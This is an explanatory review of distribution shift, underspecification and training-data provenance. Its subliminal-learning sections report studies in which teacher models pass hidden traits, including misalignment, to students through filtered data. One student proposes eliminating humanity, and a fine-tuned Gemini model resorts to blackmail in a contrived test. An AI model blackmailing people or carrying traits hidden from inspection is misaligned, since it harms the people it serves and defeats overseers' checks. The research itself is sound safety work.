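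Rebalancing the data from hospitals A and B removes the training benefit of telling them apart, but the model may still fail on unfamiliar images from a third hospital. Grisi and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's median margin and its resistance to the shortcut was 0.88 to 0.93 at centres represented in the classifiers' training data, but 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones.

Other shifts, such as a new treatment that changes the course of a disease at every hospital, do not involve a link between source and outcome. The training data for the car detector trained around Karlsruhe came from only one source, so its developers could not rebalance the data across sources.

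### What a source label is worth

In Tan and colleagues' other measurements, rebalancing improved scores pooled across groups but not the average score within groups. On the three source datasets, downsampling raised the average precision-recall score from 0.69 to 0.76 when they pooled test cases across sources. When they calculated the score within each source and averaged the results, it was 0.74 with ordinary training and 0.73 with downsampling. On the other attributes, the pooled score rose from 0.51 to 0.71, while the average within groups stayed at 0.69.

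Rebalancing therefore seems to correct errors in the differences a model learns between sources, such as overestimating everyone's risk at hospital A. It does not make the model much better at telling ill patients from healthy ones within a hospital. This correction is useful when several known sources will stay in use and their outcome rates may change, but it provides much less than general robustness.

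Source labels are also useful for testing, however the model was trained. Tan and colleagues recommend resampling the test data to vary the link between source and outcome, then measuring how quickly performance falls. A developer with records from hospitals A and B could reverse their disease rates in the test set to find out, before deployment, how much of the model's accuracy came from recognising the hospital.

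## The case that the same data can yield models of different robustness

Tan and colleagues compared rebalancing with ordinary training on the same records and found that the resulting models differed in robustness. Rebalancing is meant to change robustness, but choices made without robustness in mind can have a similar effect. Some researchers therefore doubt that any account of the training data could be enough to predict how robust a model will be. They argue that many models can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently on other data.

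### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, *underspecified* if it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. Scores on such data give no basis for choosing among these models, so the pipeline returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

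Suppose that each image has two features, a and b, and that both equal the correct label y (+1 or −1) in every training example. A model that answers with the sign of

w·a + (1 − w)·b

is always right in training, whatever weight w between 0 and 1 it uses. If b reverses in use, so that b = −y, the sum becomes (2w − 1)·y. The model is now always right if w is above ½ and always wrong if w is below ½. Nothing in the training data determines w, so chance may decide it.

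D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A model trained on photographs of these lesions must use the ink to get the best training score, so every well-trained copy will have the same defect. If the pipeline is underspecified, identically trained copies will differ from one another under the shift, which researchers can check by retraining.

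### Models that differ only in their random seed

A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as a network's starting weights or the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies had the same architecture, pretraining and images from US and Indian clinics, and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. The models' scores varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

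The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and scores on fewer images vary more by chance. A statistical test that allowed for this still found a larger spread in scores on the new camera (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but differed in reliability on the new one.

The evidence from a second medical model is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied in their accuracy on each skin type. The variation was larger than chance would usually produce for type IV (798 cases, p = 0.03) but not for type II (437 cases, p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues, who describe these results as exploratory, tested four skin types. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about one time in nine.

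The effect of the seed also depends on the shift. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier with different seeds. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, but was only 0.2 on ObjectNet images, which have unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech recognition model that differ only in their random seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on the ordinary test but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. All six started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Retraining four copies without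 dropout gave results consistent with order being the main cause, although small differences in how the hardware adds numbers could also have contributed. Three copies of a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, were within 0.06 points of each other on the ordinary test and up to 2.66 points apart on Common Voice. Three copies usually span a narrower range than six, so this smaller gap does not show that larger models are more stable.

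A developer could train several copies of a model and keep the one that does best under a shift, but its advantage may not carry over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a different kind of robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small alterations to an image will not change the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the copies' results on the two test sets was as low as 0.31.

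### The same examples with two training methods

The training method can matter more than the seed. In *Be Consistent!*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, in different ways on the same 5,000 photographs. For each photograph, GPT-4.1 had written two logically equivalent questions with answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces eight responses to each question and receives a reward for responses that are correct and agree with its answers to the equivalent question.

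The ordinary test was ConVBench, whose paired questions resemble the training questions. A pair counts toward accuracy only if the model answers both questions correctly. The test for distribution shift was V∗Bench, a separate set of visual questions.

| Training | Accuracy on ConVBench | Accuracy on V∗Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.0% | 57.7% |
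| Reinforcement learning | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 76.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave similar results on ConVBench but differed by 22.5 points on V∗Bench, where supervised fine-tuning made the original model worse. V∗Bench has only 191 questions, so the gap is about 43 questions. The standard error of such a difference is around 5 points, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap. However, Jing and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical imaging to show that, because results vary between seeds, more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another. The gap is large compared with the differences in the seed experiments, but its exact size is uncertain.

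Jing and colleagues also kept reinforcement learning but replaced the training examples with 5,000 random ones from another dataset. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points on ConVBench but by only 4.8 points, to 75.4%, on V∗Bench. In this experiment, the data mattered most on the ordinary test, ConVBench, while the training method mattered most under shift, on V∗Bench.

Someone who stresses data could reply that the two methods did not learn from the same text. Supervised fine-tuning learns from answers that another model wrote, many of them wrong, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model using its own responses. Reinforcement learning still reached 75.5% on V∗Bench when Jing and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the reward for agreement, which supports this reply. Imitating GPT-4.1's answers may therefore have caused the damage. Even then, no one could have predicted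 the result from a description of the 5,000 examples without also knowing how the model used them.

### Image generators trained without unsafe images

Removing a kind of content from the training data doesn't always remove the corresponding behaviour. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as nudity or violence. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, and used automatic classifiers to judge the resulting images.

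The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. The classifier that filtered the training data could have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model only on images that four classifiers all judged safe. It still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time. They suspect the generator can compose unsafe images from individually safe elements.

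They then took the model that had seen no unsafe images and fine-tuned it on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers judged safe. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%. A much shorter round of fine-tuning had the same effect, so overtraining on a few pictures was probably not the only cause. Fine-tuning may have raised the rate by making the model better at drawing realistic images of every kind, including unsafe ones.

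These results bear on distribution shift only indirectly, because Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of unsafe images rather than accuracy, and the shift was from ordinary prompts to adversarial ones. With harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so ordinary testing would not have revealed any difference between them.

This is also not a clean case of the same data yielding different models, because fine-tuning adds data, even if the added data are safe. Replacing the text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, with one trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, but each encoder had been trained on its own data. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated three of the training runs with another seed, the final rates agreed to within 0.4 points. The study is good evidence that knowing what the training images contain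 is not enough to predict how a model will behave, but it gives no sign that the differences are due to chance. It also supports the view that content matters, because the rate rose with the share of unsafe images.

### The reply that models trained on the same data fall on one line

The main reply to the argument from underspecification is that such differences are usually small. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested over 3,000 models to see whether the line that Taori and colleagues had found for ImageNet also appears elsewhere. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years, with each model scored on its worst region.

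The models ranged from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours. Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, but rarely off it. A developer who knew the training distribution and a model's ordinary accuracy could therefore closely predict its accuracy under these shifts without knowing anything else about its training.

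Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, rescales accuracy much as Taori and colleagues' logarithmic conversion did. If α/γ is 0.7, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 90% will score about 82% after the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any classifier chosen without knowledge of it, so the random move hardly favours one classifier over another. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

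This explanation also predicts that the line should fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, or if its direction is related to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues tested the prediction about shape by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in shifted accuracy when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

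*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing changes to images, partly supports the claim that the same data can yield models of different robustness. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher accuracy on unaltered images explained the advantage. Architecture still affected how much accuracy models lost when they were similar in size and trained on the same data.

### Where the line fails

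Miller and colleagues reported an exception to their own finding in Camelyon17, a dataset of small images of breast-cancer tissue from several hospitals. Models must identify which images contain a tumour. Those with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored between 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the variation, but strong random alterations to the training images reduced it.

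Part of the variation may come from the test set. Many of its images come from the same slides and look alike, so a model that gets one wrong will tend to get others wrong too. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under distribution shift varied more. The models do differ in accuracy at the new hospital, but one that does well there may have no advantage at another hospital.

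In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can reverse. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the models with ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relationships to some extent in four of five other datasets.

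Teney and colleagues call this *misspecification*, because the training objective rewards the use of features that cause errors under the shift. It is closer to D'Amour and colleagues' structural failure than to underspecification, since the harmful features improve the training score. The developer's choice of when to stop training still affects how much the model relies on them.

A strong overall correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also hide a negative correlation on much of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images. They then searched for a subset of images with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images,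 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. Models that did better on the ordinary test tended to do worse on these images.

Because searching for a bad result makes one easier to find, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation. Some of the selected images may have wrong labels, which would penalise the better models, but mislabelling could hardly account for 77% of a test set. The size of such subsets varied widely between datasets. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the subset with a clear reversal made up only 6% of the test images.

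The data may explain some of these exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. If noise is the cause, cleaner labels might restore the positive correlation, which would support the emphasis on data.

### How far the two views conflict

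Miller and colleagues compared models with very different ordinary accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal ones, so the two sets of experiments partly address different questions. Even when a line explains 99% of the variation among models whose accuracies range widely, two models with equal ordinary accuracy can still differ by a few points under distribution shift.

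Where the experiments overlap, they mostly agree. Taori and colleagues found a line for ObjectNet, and D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed made little difference there. Miller and colleagues also found, as D'Amour and colleagues did, that results were less predictable for some artificial corruptions. The training data therefore nearly determine robustness for some shifts and leave it largely undetermined for others. Much of the evidence for the line comes from everyday photographs, whereas the exceptions include tissue images and chest X-rays, where mistakes can harm patients, so developers of medical systems have reason not to assume that the line holds.

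*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to check this without labelled data from the new setting, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line, and on Camelyon17 neither followed a line. But this check averages over all the shifted data, so it could miss reversals like the one in the chest X-rays. *ODP-Bench* (2025) similarly reports that current methods for predicting accuracy under shift fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong misleading correlations.

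Underspecification can also be seen as a gap in the data. Images from the fifth camera would have helped separate the good retinal models from the bad ones, and training on them might have made all ten models good. This is plausible, but it helps only a developer who knows what data is missing and can obtain it. More data of a general kind did not solve the problem for D'Amour and colleagues. They also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images, and the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, against 0.1 on the ordinary test.

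A developer with good records of the retinal images could have learned that none came from the fifth camera. But the records would have been the same for all ten models, so a safety argument would also need tests of the model that clinics would use.

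## Whether checking the content can replace knowing the origin

Two identical files will have the same effect on a model whoever produced them, so a developer who could identify all the content that matters in a dataset could ignore its origin. In practice, though, an inspector may not be able to find that content without knowing where the data came from. Data that one AI model generates to train another are a good test, because researchers can control the origin completely and filter the content as strictly as they like.

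### A preference passed on through numbers

In *distillation*, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), often to get a cheaper model with similar abilities. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student also acquires traits unrelated to those outputs.

Researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) telling it to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded every response that was not a plainly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal. They repeated this with other animals and with trees. Students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12%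 for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version of the study that Nature published in April 2026.

The preference also passed through computer code. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Students trained on its number sequences became misaligned even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on its reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces when solving a maths problem, also became misaligned, although the researchers kept only correct traces that looked harmless. One misaligned student, quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026), proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. Students of aligned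 teachers did not become misaligned.

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify examples, showing a model many examples in its prompt, and reading examples themselves. None of these worked reliably.

The student models trained on number requests and then answered questions about animals, an extreme distribution shift. Testing them on more number sequences would not have revealed the preference. Their behaviour outside the training distribution depended on which teacher model had generated the numbers, and ordinary inspection of the numbers could not identify that teacher's trait.

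A teacher model can pass on abilities, which affect accuracy, in the same way as it passes on a fondness for owls. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had it generate only numbers. Students trained on those numbers got better at GSM8K. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports similar results and concludes that searching generated data for benchmark questions is not enough. Such a search can find sample contamination, but not the influence of a teacher that trained on the benchmark.

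### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. For an input x, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about Jδ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

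Δ = η · JᵀJδ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ · Δ = η · |Jδ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, and it points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the two models' outputs differ on x. This holds for any x, including a request for numbers. If the models start from different weights, their matrices differ, and the square becomes a product of two different terms, which can be negative.

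Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image network. The student learned to classify handwritten digits even though its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

The theorem does not show that any particular trait will appear in the student. It also does not directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that such a prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

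In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested other models and found that students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference, so the mechanism is still in dispute. They also added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which strengthened transmission by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This suggests that the link between an animal and certain numbers is partly an accident of a model's weights. If so, the numbers contain no meaning that a human reader could recognise.

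### How closely related the models must be

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, data from GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

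Later work weakens that restriction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models that differ in known ways, most with 160 million parameters. They repeated the number experiment under many training settings and counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
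|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A trait can pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights, but transmission was usually weak without them. One student that shared neither property with its teacher still rose by 61.1 points. Even shuffling the same pretraining data cut the median rise from 35.3 points to 6.0, so knowing that two models share a design and pretraining data is not enough to predict how strongly a trait will pass between them.

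The usefulness of generated data also depends on how well the generator matches the student, the model being trained. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) compares text from a Llama model with text from a Qwen model as training data for a Llama student. With fairly random sampling, the student assigned nearly the same average probability to both (scores of 8.88 and 8.93), yet training on them had different effects. Checking only how probable the text was would not have revealed this difference.

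### Transmission through ordinary text

Many developers use models to rewrite text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1.

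Student models trained on 10,000 paraphrases from a teacher model that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing", still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Checking the meaning of these sentences would therefore have suggested that the preference would fall. The researchers did not have people check whether the paraphrases were faithful, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

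Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* provides the most realistic evidence (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts and varied which model had written the responses. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model, like the finished Gemini 3 Flash, doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits largely disappeared when the responses came from the training data of Olmo, an open model.

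The team then selected the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts barely reduced the confusion about the year, but replacing only their Gemini responses with Olmo's eliminated it. They got the same results for blackmail using 540 prompts that led to role-play. Deleting suspect examples had failed because the remaining Gemini responses were enough to produce these behaviors.

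Google DeepMind doubts that this is subliminal learning in the original sense, because the two Gemini models started from different weights and the students' rates of the behaviour did not simply match their teachers'. Mild, hard-to-detect forms of the behaviour in the text left after filtering might explain the result. Even so, changing the model that generated the text worked after filtering had failed.

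### When the trait does not appear, or a different one does

Whether a trait learned subliminally appears can depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen's default system prompt to train students on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. In their best setting, the students chose wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with none. The figure before training was 8.9%. A developer who tests a student under one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

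Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. This does not hold in general, since *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both report transmission when all the weights are trained.

Demonstrations of subliminal learning also usually need tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Small trials are therefore misleading. Dong and colleagues trained student models on harmless-looking data from a teacher model prompted to be evil. The students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. When the researchers kept the total amount of training on animal data fixed, using more distinct examples still strengthened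 the trait, so repeating a small sample many times cannot replace a test at full scale.

The student may also acquire a related trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with preferences for particular colours, animals and cities. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. A developer who knows the teacher's trait therefore still does not know exactly what to test for in the student.

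### Finding the trait in the data

The best reply for those who would rely on inspection is that better tools can find what readers miss. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from a mathematical result. If a model with a hidden system prompt wrote the data, then under certain conditions no other prompt makes the data as probable. An inspector could therefore recover the hidden prompt by finding the prompt s that minimises

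average of −log p(y | x, s)

where x is a request in the dataset, y is the response to it, and p is the probability that the model gives to y. The proof assumes unlimited data and no filtering, and nobody can search every possible prompt. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find a string of numbers that does the work of a prompt. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

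SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences. Methods that searched for the wording directly, including one in which a language model saw examples from the data, never named it. SALVE also named the animal from data that barely changed the student. Some of that data passed on the trait after Hu and colleagues changed the training procedure, so a dataset that seems harmless under one procedure may not be harmless under another.

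This is strong evidence that the trait is in the content, as the content-based view requires. However, Hu and colleagues searched the number sequences with the same model that had generated them, so an inspector would first have to know or guess the generator. SALVE worked better without this knowledge on pairs of responses. The researchers picked 25,000 pairs from a collection of 740,000 to encourage either flattery or malice, and SALVE usually described the trait even when it used an unrelated model. It almost never raised a false alarm on randomly chosen pairs. But the researchers had built every suspect dataset to contain an effect, and a single recovered prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset.

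Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the skills needed for each task vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

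S⁻¹Δ̄

The S⁻¹ term shrinks directions in which the datasets disagree. The researchers estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on a tenth dataset. The model lost its animal preference but kept its task performance. Amplifying the direction instead made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a trait nobody had suspected. The method still depends on provenance, because the developer must know which datasets came from the same teacher.

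Other approaches look weaker. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes predicting what training would do by averaging a model's internal activity over a dataset and adding the average back in. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in such averages for number sequences. They did find a trace in the gradients, which show how training would push the model, but only when the teacher had used a steering vector rather than a prompt. To detect that trace, they needed a list of candidate animals to compare against.

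### What to record about generated data

A record of generated data should identify the exact version of the generating model and the weights it started from, because a family name such as "Qwen" does not show how closely the generating model matches the student. The record should include the system prompt as well as the requests, because the owl-loving teacher and its neutral control were the same model, and the version alone would not have distinguished their data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the prompts and the generating model affected which traits were passed on. Gisler and colleagues' results show that naming the human author is not enough if a model has paraphrased the text.

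The form of the teacher's influence matters too. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the training text itself and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The student still picked up the teacher's preference, although a record of who wrote the text would have listed only the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* reports that a hidden trigger for refusals passed weakly or not at all through text but could pass substantially through probabilities.

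A provenance record should include how the data were selected, even when no model generated them. In preliminary results from *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal just by choosing which numbers from an ordinary random-number generator to leave out of training. Filters meant to make data safe also select examples. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' outputs, but less than 1% of the controls'. The share that a filter rejects is therefore worth recording, since an inspector cannot work it out from the surviving examples alone. Deliberately planted data raise the same problem, although a reviewer of the Nature paper told Live Science that accidents seemed more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

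A developer can use these facts to identify which model to test, but the facts do not reveal a trait by themselves. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly. Zhao and Zhong's results are a reason to make those tests broad and to test the student as well.

Checking the content is enough when a developer knows in advance what to look for and can measure it in the data. Examples include copied test questions, wrong labels and the share of sketches among web images. The evidence that data can carry traits such checks miss comes almost entirely from language models trained on other models' outputs. That evidence gives little reason to distrust a count of night scenes in camera recordings, but more reason to ask which model wrote the labels.

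## How data acquisition is recorded and how complete the records are

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) recommend that dataset makers document both the limitations a careful user could find by examining the data and those that only the makers know about. An example of the second kind is when doctors at a hospital order scans mainly for their sickest patients, since the image files contain no record of the patients who weren't scanned.

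### Formats for human readers

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard formats for dataset documentation. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared the templates for five of them and broke their questions down into 138 separate pieces of information. More than half (76) appeared in only one template.

| Format | Form | Examples of information that only this template requests |
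|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | 56 questions in 7 sections | The risk that someone could identify individuals |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | 51 questions, with the answers shown in interactive panels | Who wrote the documentation and how well they knew the data |
| Accountability Documentation | Three documents that follow the stages of development | Ethical impact, cost of collection, related datasets |
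| Healthsheet | 83 questions in 11 sections | Inclusion criteria, countries of collection, number of people |
| Data Card | 15 themes with several fields each | Statistics for every field, treatment of outliers |

The Healthsheet adds medical questions to the Datasheet. Only the Healthsheet has explicit questions about inclusion criteria and countries of collection, which is odd because both matter for distribution shift in any field. Authors can complete the Datasheet without this information, though careful ones may include it in their answers to its many open-ended questions.

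Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe language datasets. They cover the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators.

For health data, Alderman and colleagues present the recommendations of STANDING Together, a project with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. Eighteen recommendations cover what documentation should contain, and eleven cover how developers should use datasets, but the project did not design a new form. It treats missing information as a limitation of the dataset, so a dataset maker who does not know how the labels were produced should say so.

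A dataset's *data origin* is the event or setting that first produced the data, while its *source datasets* are any existing collections its makers drew on. This distinction is useful because two datasets with different names may share a data origin. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other might then mistake familiar data for a new setting.

Heinke and colleagues broke the documentation recommendations down into 51 pieces of information. Of the five templates, the Healthsheet covers the most, with 29 (57%), and the Data Card covers the fewest, with 16 (31%). Thirteen pieces appear in none of the templates, including any bias that labelling introduced. This omission matters because differences in labelling between hospitals can cause concept shift. The percentages depend on judgements about which questions are equivalent, and an author can add fields to a Data Card beyond those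 in its template.

### Formats for software

Documents written for people are hard for software to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of about a hundred AI models, including 38 for information about training. Machine-readable formats avoid this problem by using fixed field names.

W3C PROV is a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing the history of a piece of data. It defines standard links between entities (such as an image collection), activities (such as removing blurred images) and agents (the people or organisations responsible). A PROV record could state that a radiology department ran a filter on version 1 of a collection to generate version 2. PROV suits records of custody and processing, but it has no dedicated fields for why the filter existed or which patients it removed, so users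 have to add their own.

Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files and fields so that machine-learning software can load them. It also covers basic facts such as the publisher and licence, and an optional extension covers collection and labelling. Websites can generate much of the basic description automatically, but someone who knows how the data was collected still has to describe that process.

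### A record for a hospital image dataset

Suppose a hospital releases chest X-rays for training a model to detect pneumonia. The record below is fictional, but the STANDING Together recommendations cover every entry in it.

| Entry | What the record states | What it reveals about shift |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One city hospital with a large cancer centre | Patients elsewhere may differ in age and in how often they have pneumonia (covariate and label shift) |
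| Device | Scanner A until June 2019, scanner B afterwards | Images from other scanners may look different (covariate shift) |
| Dates | January 2016 to December 2021 | Patients, disease rates and medical practice may have changed since (any type of shift) |
| Inclusion rule | Adults who had a CT scan within a week of the X-ray | Pneumonia is probably more common in the dataset than among all patients who have X-rays (label shift, and possibly others) |
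| Labelling | Positive if the CT report mentions pneumonia | A hospital that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays alone may give the same image a different label (concept shift) |
| Exclusions | No images from portable machines | The dataset has few patients who were too ill to leave their beds (poor coverage) |
| Licence | Non-commercial research only | Nothing |
| Identifier | Version 2.1, with a permanent identifier | Nothing by itself, but it shows which files the record describes |

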